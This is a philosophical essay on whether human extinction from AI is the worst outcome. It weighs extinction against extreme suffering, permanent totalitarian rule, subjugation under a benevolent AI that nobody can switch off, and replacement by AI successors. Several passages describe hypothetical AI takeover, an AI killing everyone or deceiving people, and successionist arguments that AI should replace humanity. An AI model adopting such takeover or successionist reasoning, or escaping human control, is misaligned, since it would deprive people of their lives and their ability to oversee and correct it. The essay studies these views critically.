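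The closest existing studies each cover only part of the question. Coleman and colleagues asked people in two countries how bad extinction would be, but did not ask about other outcomes. The survey of American voters and experts asked about impact separately from likelihood for many AI scenarios, but it covered one country and used rating scales. Awad and colleagues surveyed people in many countries, and Salomon and colleagues used paired comparisons, but neither study asked about the future of humanity. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues thought the evidence did not yet allow firm conclusions about how people weigh one AI risk against another, because surveys list such different risks and ask such different questions about them. Their review concentrates on North America and Europe.

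## Why different ethical theories might agree that extinction is worst

Until someone runs a survey like that, the belief that people everywhere would rank extinction as the worst outcome rests mainly on philosophical argument. Its supporters claim that people agree more readily about evils than about goods, and that each of the main ethical theories gives some reason to consider extinction a very great evil. Both claims are plausible, but together they don't quite show that extinction is the worst outcome.

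### Agreement on evils

Death, pain, disability and captivity get in the way of almost anything a person might want to do, whereas the goods people pursue often exclude one another. A monk and a property developer want very different lives, but a broken back would ruin the plans of both. The American philosopher Bernard Gert based his theory of morality on a list of such evils. He held that all rational people want to avoid death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure unless they have a reason not to, but that they can disagree about which of these evils is worse.

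Thomas Hobbes based the political theory of *Leviathan* (1651) on a single evil, violent death. He denied that all people aim at one highest good, since they call "good" whatever they desire. But he thought that nearly everyone fears violent death, and that this fear gives them a reason to accept a ruler strong enough to keep the peace. A violent AI takeover that left no survivors would bring such a death to everyone. However, Hobbes knew that people sometimes fear other things more than death. He wrote in *De Cive* that most people would rather lose their lives than suffer insult, and in *Leviathan* that eternal torment is a greater punishment than death.

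Two of the best-known attempts to base politics on a shared evil, by Hobbes and the political theorist Judith Shklar, start from different evils. Hobbes started from violent death and would give a ruler overwhelming power to prevent it. Shklar's essay "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) starts from cruelty, by which she mainly meant the pain that the strong deliberately inflict on the weak. She thought governments were the most dangerous offenders, so she would limit their power. On AI, a follower of Hobbes might dread extinction most and accept a world authority to prevent it, while a follower of Shklar might dread that authority more.

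John Rawls argued that people with lasting disagreements about religion and philosophy can live under common rules without one group imposing its values on the rest. They need to agree only on principles for a particular subject, and they can accept those principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". He applied this idea to state institutions, and Gabriel (2020) extends it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. Gabriel argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everybody of it by evidence and reason. If engineers designed powerful AI systems around that theory, they would impose it on people who reject it. He therefore thinks engineers should look for principles that people widely consider fair.

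Human rights are one of Gabriel's candidates. People have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, some because they think human life is sacred and others because they think rights are a proven way of limiting harm. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have much wider support than rights to goods and services, as one would expect if people agree more readily about what is bad than about what is good. But he points out that a right not to be harmed gives limited guidance, because it rules out certain actions but doesn't specify which goals to pursue.

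Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus on AI. He discusses a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but disagreement over what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that a consensus needs deep and inclusive discussion to have real value, partly because people have a right to speak about such matters and partly because nobody has a monopoly on the truth. So even if a dozen philosophers with similar training all condemned extinction, their agreement wouldn't be a global consensus.

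In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people often settle on a particular result while leaving the underlying principles open. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species, some because they feel a duty to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems or because the species might yield a medicine. A legislature can pass a law protecting the species without deciding which reason is correct. Human extinction looks like a similar case, since people could agree that it is the worst outcome for different reasons.

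### The reasons each theory gives

Total utilitarians count the wellbeing of people who don't exist yet, so if future lives would be good on the whole, extinction destroys an enormous amount of value. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everybody would rank these in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was worse than the step from peace to 99%, because humanity could recover from the smaller war and go on for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree, and in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert reports experiments that support that prediction.

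Parfit's judgement depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. Let *N* be the value of the lives that people alive today have ahead of them, *F* the value of all later lives, and *r* the chance that the surviving 1% rebuild and have the future that humanity would have had anyway. The losses are:

- from peace to 99% dead: 0.99*N* + (1 − *r*)*F*
- from 99% to 100% dead: 0.01*N* + *rF*

The step to extinction is worse if (2*r* − 1)*F* is greater than 0.98*N*. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasted another ten million years, which is over 60,000 times the present population. With a future that large, the condition holds if *r* is just over one half. A total utilitarian who expects the survivors to fail should say that most of the damage is done by the time 99% are dead, because the long future is probably lost too.

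Whether *F* is positive or negative matters even more. If future lives would contain more suffering than happiness, as some suffering-focused philosophers fear, a total utilitarian should consider extinction better than survival.

Parfit noticed that people who care little about the sum of happiness could reach the same conclusion. They might value science, the arts and progress towards a just world, all of which would end with us. *Why prevent human extinction?* describes a family of such views, whose supporters think it is too narrow to count only the welfare of future people.

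On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. People who never exist don't miss anything, so extinction is bad because of what happens to the people alive at the time. A violent extinction would still mean 8 billion deaths. But killing everyone would mean only 80 million more deaths than killing 99% of people, so people who hold this view normally reject Parfit's comparison of the gaps.

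Parfit argued against person-affecting views using the Non-Identity Problem. Suppose a government uses up the country's natural resources. The policy changes where people work and whom they marry, so two centuries later everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. They live rather badly, but the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. Most people still think there is something wrong with the policy. Parfit concluded that we need a principle about the quality and quantity of lives, regardless of who lives them.

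If quantity counts, the lives that extinction prevents may count too. A defender of person-affecting views could accept part of this without accepting Parfit's conclusion about extinction, because it is consistent to think that any future people should live well and that there don't have to be any.

Contractualists in the tradition of T. M. Scanlon think an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the reasons about pain, death and trauma. Scanlon's theory gives weight to objections that individuals could raise on their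 own behalf, and people who are never born can't raise any. The loss of civilisation counts only if it affects somebody.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualism itself doesn't rule out merely possible people having a claim to be brought into existence. If they are right, contractualists could object to extinction on behalf of everyone it prevents from living. But if possible people have such claims, a couple who decide against a third child seem to owe that child an explanation. A contractualist could say that the parents' interests outweigh the child's claim, but would then need to say why parents' interests don't also outweigh such claims when every couple makes the same decision.

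Kantians start from the dignity of rational beings, whom nobody may use merely as a means. Killing everyone would wrong each person killed, and gambling with everyone's life for profit might wrong them even if everyone survived. It is less clear that a Kantian must regret a world without people, since respecting rational beings does not obviously require ensuring that more of them will exist. But Kant wrote in the *Critique of Judgment* that without human beings creation would be a wasteland with no final purpose. The philosopher Hans Jonas later proposed a duty, modelled on Kant's moral law, to avoid actions that destroy the future possibility of human life.

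In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) also appeal to rationality, along with sentience and consciousness, to argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane, who holds that something is important to the extent that it contributes to the overall value of the domain it belongs to. If nothing beyond Earth has any value, then life on Earth matters on a cosmic scale, and humans perhaps matter most of all. But they also quote Kahane as saying that even pessimists can accept that life on Earth has intrinsic value, because they think that value is negative. Cosmic importance therefore makes extinction more significant but doesn't show that it would be bad.

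Lavazza and Vilaça also conclude that if humanity ever faces extinction from something like climate change or a virus, it should create sentient or rational artificial successors that could preserve part of its value. Many people who fear AI would dislike this conclusion. But someone who thinks extinction is terrible because it would end rational life can think it much less terrible if machines carried that life on.

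Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) is about how people alive now depend on future people. In one of his thought experiments, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in what they were doing. A researcher working on a cancer treatment that will take sixty years to develop would have little reason to continue, and he suspects that much art and scholarship would come to seem pointless too. If so, our lives get much of their value from people who will live after us.

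One objection is that everyone who has thought about it knows humanity will eventually die out, and most still live contentedly. Perhaps a distant end doesn't spoil present projects the way a near one does, though it is hard to say how distant it would have to be. The bigger difficulty for comparing cultures is that Scheffler is predicting how people would feel, and someone who lives mainly for prayer or for evenings with friends might feel less of the loss than a university professor.

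Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to try to sustain it. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* places Frick among philosophers who stress conserving valuable things that already exist. People who want to save a coral reef don't usually feel obliged to fill the oceans with as many reefs as possible. Likewise, a person who values humanity for its own sake can want it to survive without wanting 500 trillion more people.

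But it is hard to say exactly what has to survive, and Frick leaves this open. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, doubts that most people think of humanity as simply all living humans, and suggests that they see it as more like a corporate entity, independent of its individual members. If that entity includes art, science and self-government, it might not survive even if an AI kept a few million people in comfortable captivity. Someone who takes this view could consider subjugation nearly as bad as extinction, and for the same reason.

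Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) collects reasons to prevent extinction from several traditions, so that readers don't have to accept any single theory. He argues that extinction would kill everyone now alive and destroy a future that could be far longer and better than anything so far. He adds that we would fail our ancestors, who built up knowledge and institutions over thousands of generations for us to pass on, and would lose any chance to put right the wrongs they did. He also thinks we can judge a civilisation's character as we would a person's, and a person who constantly risked death for small thrills would seem reckless and impatient.

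The list lets people with different values support the same cause, much as in Sunstein's endangered species example. But each of them may accept only some of Ord's reasons. Someone moved only by the point about character has a reason to prevent extinction, but perhaps a weak one, since a civilisation could also show recklessness by risking a collapse that it survives.

### Going extinct and being extinct

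Ethical theories may object to different aspects of extinction. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, from Being Extinct, the state in which no humans remain, much as dying differs from being dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process is bad, for example because people suffer or die early. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is a loss in addition to any harm in the process.

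The two kinds of view can't be told apart by asking about a massacre, which both condemn. A better test is an extinction with nothing wrong in the process. Suppose that over the next 120 years everyone freely decides not to have children. Machines grow the food and look after the old, the last people have plenty of company for as long as possible, and nobody is frightened or in pain. Here is roughly what each view implies:

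| View | Judgement of a painless, voluntary extinction |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | A colossal loss, if future lives would have been good |
| Person-affecting views | Not bad, provided nobody who ever exists is worse off |
| Contractualism, as Finneron-Burns reads it | Not wrong, provided nobody suffers against their will |
| Kantian views | Disputed: no one's rights are violated, but rational life ends |
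| Scheffler's account | Bad at least to the extent that the last people find their lives emptier |
| Frick's account | A loss, because humanity is valuable for its own sake |
| Ord's case | Still a loss of the future and a break with the past |

Utilitarians have disagreed sharply about whether it would be wrong for humanity to die out by choice. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, who defended a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, saw no obligation to keep the species going if people would rather not have children.

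In practice, someone with a person-affecting view might still worry about a voluntary extinction, because the last generations could have too few doctors, no grandchildren and a growing sense that what they do is pointless. The table includes so many conditions because the machines in the example are meant to solve the practical problems but may not prevent the despair that Scheffler predicts.

Suppose the people in this case were happy to have children until an AI talked them out of it. If the AI used honest arguments and people were free to ignore them, equivalence theorists may not object. If it deceived them, contractualists and Kantians can object to the deception, even though nobody feels pain.

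Now suppose instead that an AI kills everyone instantly in their sleep, which is painless but not voluntary. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us because we aren't there to experience it, so his followers would struggle to find anyone the killing harms. Most philosophers disagree and think death harms people by depriving them of good years. A contractualist or Kantian can also point out that nobody consented. So even some equivalence theorists would call this extinction terrible, while others who accepted Epicurus's view would have trouble saying what was bad about it.

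Humanity could go extinct voluntarily if people gradually stopped having children because they found AI companions more patient than spouses and less tiring than young children. No government would have to plan this, and nobody would have to die early. It would resemble Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario, in which AIs give humans a graceful exit. Ethical theories that all oppose a violent AI takeover would disagree about this future, and so might two people who both told a pollster that human extinction would be terrible.

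### From "very bad" to "worst"

Even for a violent extinction, the arguments so far show only that it would be wrong under each theory, not that it would be the worst outcome. Showing that would require comparing extinction with the other outcomes, which are often wrong for the same reasons. For example, a Kantian who objects to killing rational beings also objects to enslaving them.

A regime that kept 8 billion people in captivity for a thousand generations would hold 8 trillion people in all. On a person-affecting view, extinction harms the 8 billion alive when it happens, whereas the regime harms everyone who lives under it. If the captives' lives are worse than no life, the regime could easily be the worse outcome. If the captives are contented, a total utilitarian will probably prefer the regime to extinction because it contains so much happiness, but some Kantians might not. The theories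 therefore disagree about which outcome is worse, and not just about how much worse it is.

People had a similar disagreement during the Cold War. McMahan (1986) refers to "the old debate" over whether it would be better to be "red" or dead. Both sides could agree that nuclear destruction would be appalling and still differ over whether Soviet rule would be worse. McMahan thought the slogan greatly oversimplified the choice, because no policy offered a stark choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. But he also thought comparing the two outcomes had a place in one type of argument. The earlier example of the surveillance state involves the same sort of comparison.

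People who agree that extinction is worst can still disagree about what to give up to prevent it. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut the chance that it kills everyone from 2% to 1%. About 60 million people die each year, so around 600 million would die during the delay. Assume, very generously, that advanced AI would have saved them all. Someone with a person-affecting view who counts lives would oppose the delay, because the 80 million people it saves on average (1% of 8 billion) are far fewer than the 600 million who die. A total utilitarian who accepts Sagan's figure would support it, because it saves 5 trillion lives on average (1% of 500 trillion).

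On many versions of contractualism, we compare the strongest objection any one person could make to the delay with the strongest anyone could make to going ahead, rather than adding up the numbers. A patient who will certainly die without a cure seems to have a stronger objection than a healthy person who faces an extra 1% risk of death. But contractualists disagree about how to treat risks, so some might well favour the delay.

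Supporters of the convergence argument can reply that, as with red lines, a ban with few downsides doesn't require a complete ranking. In Sunstein's example, legislators can agree on a law against releasing AI systems that might kill everyone without settling whether unborn people have claims. The theories also agree most about the kind of extinction that worries supporters of such laws, few of whom worry about a painless and voluntary one.

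Even ethical theories that give no weight to the far future can justify a lot of effort to prevent extinction. The United States has roughly 340 million people, and its agencies often value saving one life at $10 million or more when they assess regulations. A measure that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average. At $10 million each, that would be worth $3.4 trillion, without counting anyone not yet born. Legislators would have to believe that the risk was large enough to cut by that much, but that is a question of likelihood rather than ethics.

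The agreement becomes less secure as the measures require greater sacrifices. Gabriel says that an overlapping consensus has to be stable, meaning that people still endorse its principles after seeing them in practice. Required safety tests before release might easily keep everyone's support. A ten-year halt that kept a cure for cancer from people already ill might lose some of it, because those who agreed for the sake of everyone alive today would have a reason to withdraw, while those concerned with the next ten million years would want to continue.

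## Arguments that other outcomes are worse than extinction

A person can accept every argument that extinction would be terrible and still think some futures would be worse. The most common examples are futures in which humans or other minds survive but suffer, or live under a permanent tyranny. Some writers think extinction would be no great loss if it were painless, or if the right successors took over.

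### Extreme suffering

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue that a bad enough future could contain more suffering than all of history, while extinction would end human suffering. They object that people who discuss the far future often treat utopia and extinction as the only possibilities. They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets lead to utopia, others to great happiness with some serious suffering, and the worst to suffering on an unprecedented scale.

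An AI could cause extreme suffering without intending to. If it were indifferent to suffering, it might settle other star systems with worker machines, or simulate past Earths for scientific purposes, and some of the minds it created might suffer. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such by-products "incidental" s-risks and contrasts them with "agential" ones, in which powerful beings do harm on purpose. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a faction that threatens to create suffering in order to extort concessions from more compassionate rivals. Any of these futures could also include human extinction.

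Even total utilitarians would rank a future of almost nothing but torment below extinction. People disagree more about futures that mix happiness and suffering. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an s-risk in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. A total utilitarian would probably consider that future very good, but someone else might think that no amount of happiness could justify 10²⁵ miserable lives.

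Althaus and Gloor describe this difference as an exchange rate. Let *H* be the expected future happiness if humanity survives, *S* the expected future suffering, and *k* the units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Survival is better than extinction only if *H*/*S* is greater than *k*. Some prominent effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, told Althaus and Gloor that they expect *H*/*S* to be a million to one. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too high, because such confidence would require enormous evidence. But they accept that the ratio is probably above one, and plausibly quite a bit higher, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally.

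So two people who both set *k* at 10 can disagree about whether extinction would be worse than survival because they disagree about what is likely, with one expecting a ratio of 5 and the other a ratio of 100. Althaus and Gloor also concede that an indifferent AI might accidentally create happy minds as well as suffering ones. Their argument that accidents would do more harm than good therefore relies partly on giving suffering extra weight.

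Negative utilitarians hold that we should minimise suffering and that happiness can't compensate for it, which makes *k* infinite. Karl Popper suggested in 1945 that governments should aim to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. The philosopher R. N. Smart replied in 1958 that, on this principle, a ruler with a weapon that could painlessly kill everyone would have a duty to use it. Negative utilitarianism also seems to imply that an empty world is better than a paradise in which one person pricks a finger. Most people who worry about extreme suffering therefore hold milder views, such as that *k* is high but finite, or that happiness can outweigh a pinprick but not torture.

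People who give great weight to suffering still have practical reasons not to welcome extinction. Althaus and Gloor advise them to cooperate with people who want humanity to survive, partly because values differ and a surviving humanity could still change its mind about what matters. An attempt to end the world might also fail and lead to something much worse.

Knutsson (2025) raises a similar concern in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, without adding up happiness and suffering. He imagines driving a badly injured person to hospital so fast that nearby pedestrians face a slightly higher risk of injury. This seems right if it prevents chronic pain, but wrong if it only makes someone's pleasure more intense, because the pedestrians would then bear the risk for a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad. If creating happy people is also a pure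 benefit, it is hard to justify exposing others to a risk of extreme suffering for a large and happy future. Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to ones that don't make large-scale severe suffering more likely.

This argument is a stronger objection to settling the galaxy than to preventing a massacre. Stopping an AI from killing 8 billion people reduces something very bad, as the drive to the hospital does. But a strict suffering-focused view could still rank an instant, painless extinction above a future in which even a small minority lived in agony.

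### Benatar and painless extinction

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues that coming into existence is always a harm, even for people with happy lives. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, Benatar restates the asymmetry on which he bases this conclusion:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody misses it |

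Benatar thinks never existing is better than existing, however much pleasure the life would have contained. Never existing avoids pain (first row), and the lack of pleasure is no disadvantage (second row), because it is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

He defends the table by pointing to other judgements it would explain. We are sad about people who suffer in distant places, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Couples have a duty not to have a child they know would be miserable, but no duty to have one who would be happy.

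Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) argues that it would be better if humanity died out because no new people were created, according to the University of Cape Town's abstract. Crooked Timber's 2008 discussion of the book says he thinks we have a powerful reason to bring about extinction by permissible means, such as not having children, but not by murder. On his view, a violent AI takeover would still be a catastrophe, but a painless and voluntary extinction would not deprive anybody of anything. His view also leads to the opposite of Parfit's conclusion about near-extinction, because survivors who rebuilt would harm billions of new people by creating them.

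The philosopher David Spurrett doubts that people widely accept Benatar's supporting judgements. Many religious people think God commanded them to have children, and many nationalists think they owe children to the nation. Benatar replies that neither group has children for the children's own sake, so neither contradicts him. His reply seems right, but he also dismisses some ordinary ways of talking about having children as the views of people "unschooled in these matters", and notes that almost all philosophers who write about future people accept that there is no duty to create happy people. Relying on philosophers' judgements may be a reasonable way to do ethics, but those judgements are weak evidence about what people across cultures believe.

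Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts everything in the table but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose Jane Doe either has an exceptionally good life with some pain in it or never exists. Draper thinks her pain would be bad whether or not she ever exists, but her pleasure has value only if she exists. Her life is better than never existing by the standards that apply if she exists, but worse by the standards that apply if she doesn't, because those give her pleasure no value. Benatar can get a single answer only by keeping just the standards that the two outcomes share, which means counting the pain and ignoring the pleasure. Draper prefers to use both sets of standards and concludes that the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

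If Draper is right, extinction neither benefits nor harms the people it prevents from living. Draper also stresses that Benatar only compares what is better or worse for a particular person, and takes no position on whether a happy life would make the world better. Someone who values humanity for its own sake, as Frick does, could accept Benatar's asymmetry and still regret a painless extinction.

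### Permanent totalitarian rule

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about lasting tyranny in *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book on dangers to humanity. The chapter begins with the twentieth century, when totalitarian governments in Russia, Germany, China and elsewhere killed over 100 million civilians. In excerpts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan says the best thing about these regimes is that the main ones did not last very long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck.

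Caplan thinks succession is the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. Each dictator dies, and the next may not believe in the system. A regime could protect its future leaders from outside influence, but it would then fall behind freer rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger. He considers anything that solves the succession problem the great technological danger. An AI that doesn't age would solve it completely, and so might an AI that kept following a dead founder's instructions.

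On Econlib in 2008, Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He calls such a government "very bad", yet says he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against other global risks will lead to one. A survey that asked him only how much he worries would miss most of his view. He also warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday might persuade people to create a world government, which could then become totalitarian.

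*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a regime able to last for centuries or millennia would be as bad as extinction or worse, because it would trap its victims in misery with almost no prospect of relief. Victims of earlier tyrannies had at least some hope that their grandchildren would be free.

An "unrecoverable dystopia", as Ord (2020) uses the term in *The precipice*, need not be worse than extinction. He defines it as a world with civilisation intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", and groups it with extinction because both destroy humanity's potential. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he mentions "a world in chains" alongside a ruined world whose people must live as foragers forever. These futures might lose similar amounts of potential, but the foragers could still have good marriages and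 tell jokes, and most people would much rather be one of them than a prisoner. If extinction has a value of zero, a world of "little or no value" is roughly level with it, and only a dystopia of negative value would be worse.

According to an EA Forum entry on dystopia, Ord classifies dystopias by whether none, only some or most of their inhabitants want them. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard example of a dystopia enforced by a minority. In a dystopia that most inhabitants want, people might report in surveys that they are perfectly happy.

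One reason to doubt that a supposedly permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction is that it might end. If a regime has a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting that long, it would need to reduce its yearly chance of collapse to about 0.07%. No past government is known to have been that secure, though none had machines that ran constantly and always followed its orders.

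The other reason is Caplan's own argument that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime that had AI and only wanted to keep power might leave people alone most of the time. But it might also share Stalin's ambitions and have better tools for pursuing them.

### Subjugation or extinction

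The case for preferring subjugation to extinction is that life without political freedom can still be worth living. People have fallen in love, raised children and made music under almost every kind of oppression. A total utilitarian would therefore prefer a large population with slightly good lives to no population. Someone with a person-affecting view could agree, because the people alive now would go on living.

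Survivors might also become free again. By definition they can't remove or resist the ruler, but a junta's heirs could start a civil war, or the ruling AI could break down. In the earlier example, a regime holds 8 trillion people captive over a thousand generations. Suppose each captive's life is as bad as an ordinary life is good, and that 500 trillion people live ordinary lives after the regime falls. The gain would be more than sixty times the loss, so a total utilitarian should prefer this captivity to extinction if the chance of eventual liberation is above 1.6% (8 divided by 500).

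The captives might not accept that calculation, since the people who would gain will be born after the captives are dead. Knutsson's point about pure benefits applies here, and contractualists could ask how anyone could justify the calculation to a person in the four-hundredth generation. The argument also fails if lock-in is complete, because liberation is then impossible.

If there is no hope of liberation, the comparison depends on how bad the captives' lives are, which would be hard to find out by asking them. Amartya Sen has pointed out that people in severe deprivation often adjust their desires to what seems possible and may report being satisfied. Captives may also be afraid to complain, or may want to go on living mainly because they fear death or have children to look after. So their wish to survive is some evidence, but not very strong evidence, that their lives are worth living.

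A person can also want to go on living in captivity without wanting anyone else to be born into it. In January 1856, Margaret Garner, who had escaped from slavery in Kentucky, killed her two-year-old daughter as slave catchers closed in, because she didn't want the child to grow up a slave. Most enslaved parents did not do this, and many fought hard to keep their families together. Her decision shows how bad someone who had lived in slavery could think such a life would be. A person who expected every future generation to be born captive could prefer that there be none, while still hoping to live to old age.

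People who appeal to dignity may think subjugation is worse than death even when captives don't suffer much. On this view, living at another's mercy degrades a person whether or not they mind it. Patrick Henry expressed this idea when he said "give me liberty, or give me death," but he was speaking for himself. A government that chose extinction over subjugation would be choosing for 8 billion people, many of whom would rather live. This objection matters especially to Kantians, who care most about dignity, because killing people without their consent to protect their dignity does not seem to respect them.

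### A benevolent ruler

Suppose instead that an AI takes control and governs well. It cures diseases and prevents wars, and people live longer and happier lives than before. They still live in subjugation, because nobody can overrule the AI or switch it off.

If only happiness matters, this outcome is better than the present world, and loss of control is bad only when it leads to misery. But some philosophers think a good life requires certain things whether or not they make people happy, including control over one's own life. They would count the ruler's control as a harm, though better health might outweigh it. Alexis de Tocqueville worried in the 1830s about a mild despotism that would look after people's pleasures and keep them in permanent childhood.

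The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would object even if the AI never interfered with anybody. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at its own discretion, whether or not it does. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master lets the slave do as he likes but could change his mind at any time, so the slave has good reason to flatter him and watch his moods. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree because he depends on his master's will.

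People under a benevolent AI would be in the slave's position. This would be true even if they had voted the AI into power but could never vote it out, because Pettit doesn't think consent solves the problem. He accepts government interference in people's lives if citizens share control over it. If citizens could correct or replace the AI, it wouldn't dominate them, but then they wouldn't have lost control. For Pettit, losing control to an AI with power over us is therefore bad in itself. An AI that nobody could shut down wouldn't dominate anyone if it had no power over them.

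An AI probably wouldn't need to be conscious to dominate people, since Pettit treats companies and states as agents that can do so. It would be enough that the AI pursued goals and could decide to interfere. A defender of the AI could compare it to a storm, which limits what people can do without dominating them, but a storm has no will.

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object to Pettit's theory itself. They argue that a powerful person reduces others' freedom only to the extent that he is likely to interfere. If engineers could prove that the AI would stay kind and not interfere with people's choices, Carter and Kramer would say people had lost little freedom. No one has such proof about a real ruler, which may be why the kindly master seems so worrying. The proof would reassure people who mainly worry about what the AI might do, but those who agree with Pettit would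 still object.

Even if Pettit is right, it doesn't follow that benevolent rule is worse than extinction. Extinction would end domination, but nobody would be free in either outcome, so a republican who wants there to be free people might prefer the one with living people in it. Only someone who thinks being dominated outweighs everything good in a person's life would rank benevolent rule as worse.

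### Successors

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called our machine descendants "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and thought we should be as proud of them as parents are of their children. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile survey of such views, quotes a 1989 article where he calls himself "an author who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, thinks that succession to AI is inevitable, that AIs might displace us from existence, and that we should not resist.

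The fact that an outcome is inevitable doesn't make it good. Death is inevitable, for example, but people still see doctors to delay it. Other successionists argue that the outcome would be good. Truthdig quotes Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, as calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page accused someone who disagreed of speciesism, meaning prejudice in favour of one's own species. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that if we can create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources.

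Shiller's conclusion is hard for a total utilitarian to avoid, because if only total wellbeing matters, it shouldn't matter who has it. The philosopher Timothy Murphy, whose work Lavazza and Vilaça discuss, raises a related problem for people who want humanity to continue because of the benefits of human life. The same reasoning could favour descendants who enjoy greater benefits and are no longer human.

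The dispute is largely about whether minds that inherited human values would preserve what extinction destroys. If the successors are conscious, keep their promises, care about justice and still read Tang poetry, a total utilitarian could hold that nothing important had been lost. A Kantian could be glad that rational life continued, unless the successors had killed us. If the successors aren't conscious, the total utilitarian would say that the universe has lost everything of value, even if it is full of activity. Nobody currently knows how to tell whether a given machine would be conscious.

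Lavazza and Vilaça want successors only if humanity is doomed anyway, but they suggest that even a superintelligent AI that wiped us out could be a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what we had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and went on to have both good and bad descendants. But a good successor would be no consolation to the people killed. A machine trained on human writing also may not share the values in it, just as a historian can study fascism without being a fascist.

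If a company in California trained the AI successors mostly on English text, they might preserve some cultures' values and traditions well and others hardly at all. A Quechua farmer could reasonably think that such a succession would end her people's way of life as surely as any other extinction.

Critics also object that successionists would let humanity disappear without its consent. According to Truthdig, most philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour extinction insist that it be voluntary, whereas a belief in cosmic evolution is compatible with a violent takeover. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, have made conflicting statements about how much humans matter. One issue of their newsletter says they love humans and count human flourishing among their core values, while another says the ideology "isn't human-centric".

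Truthdig also objects that some writers use "humanity" to include conscious posthuman descendants, so that *Homo sapiens* could die out without any "human extinction". This usage is confusing, because two people who both want to prevent human extinction could want opposite things. But the article goes too far when it counts Ord among those who are indifferent to the fate of our species. Its evidence is that he thinks humanity would probably have to change greatly to reach its full potential, but someone can hope their descendants will change without wanting somebody else to replace them.

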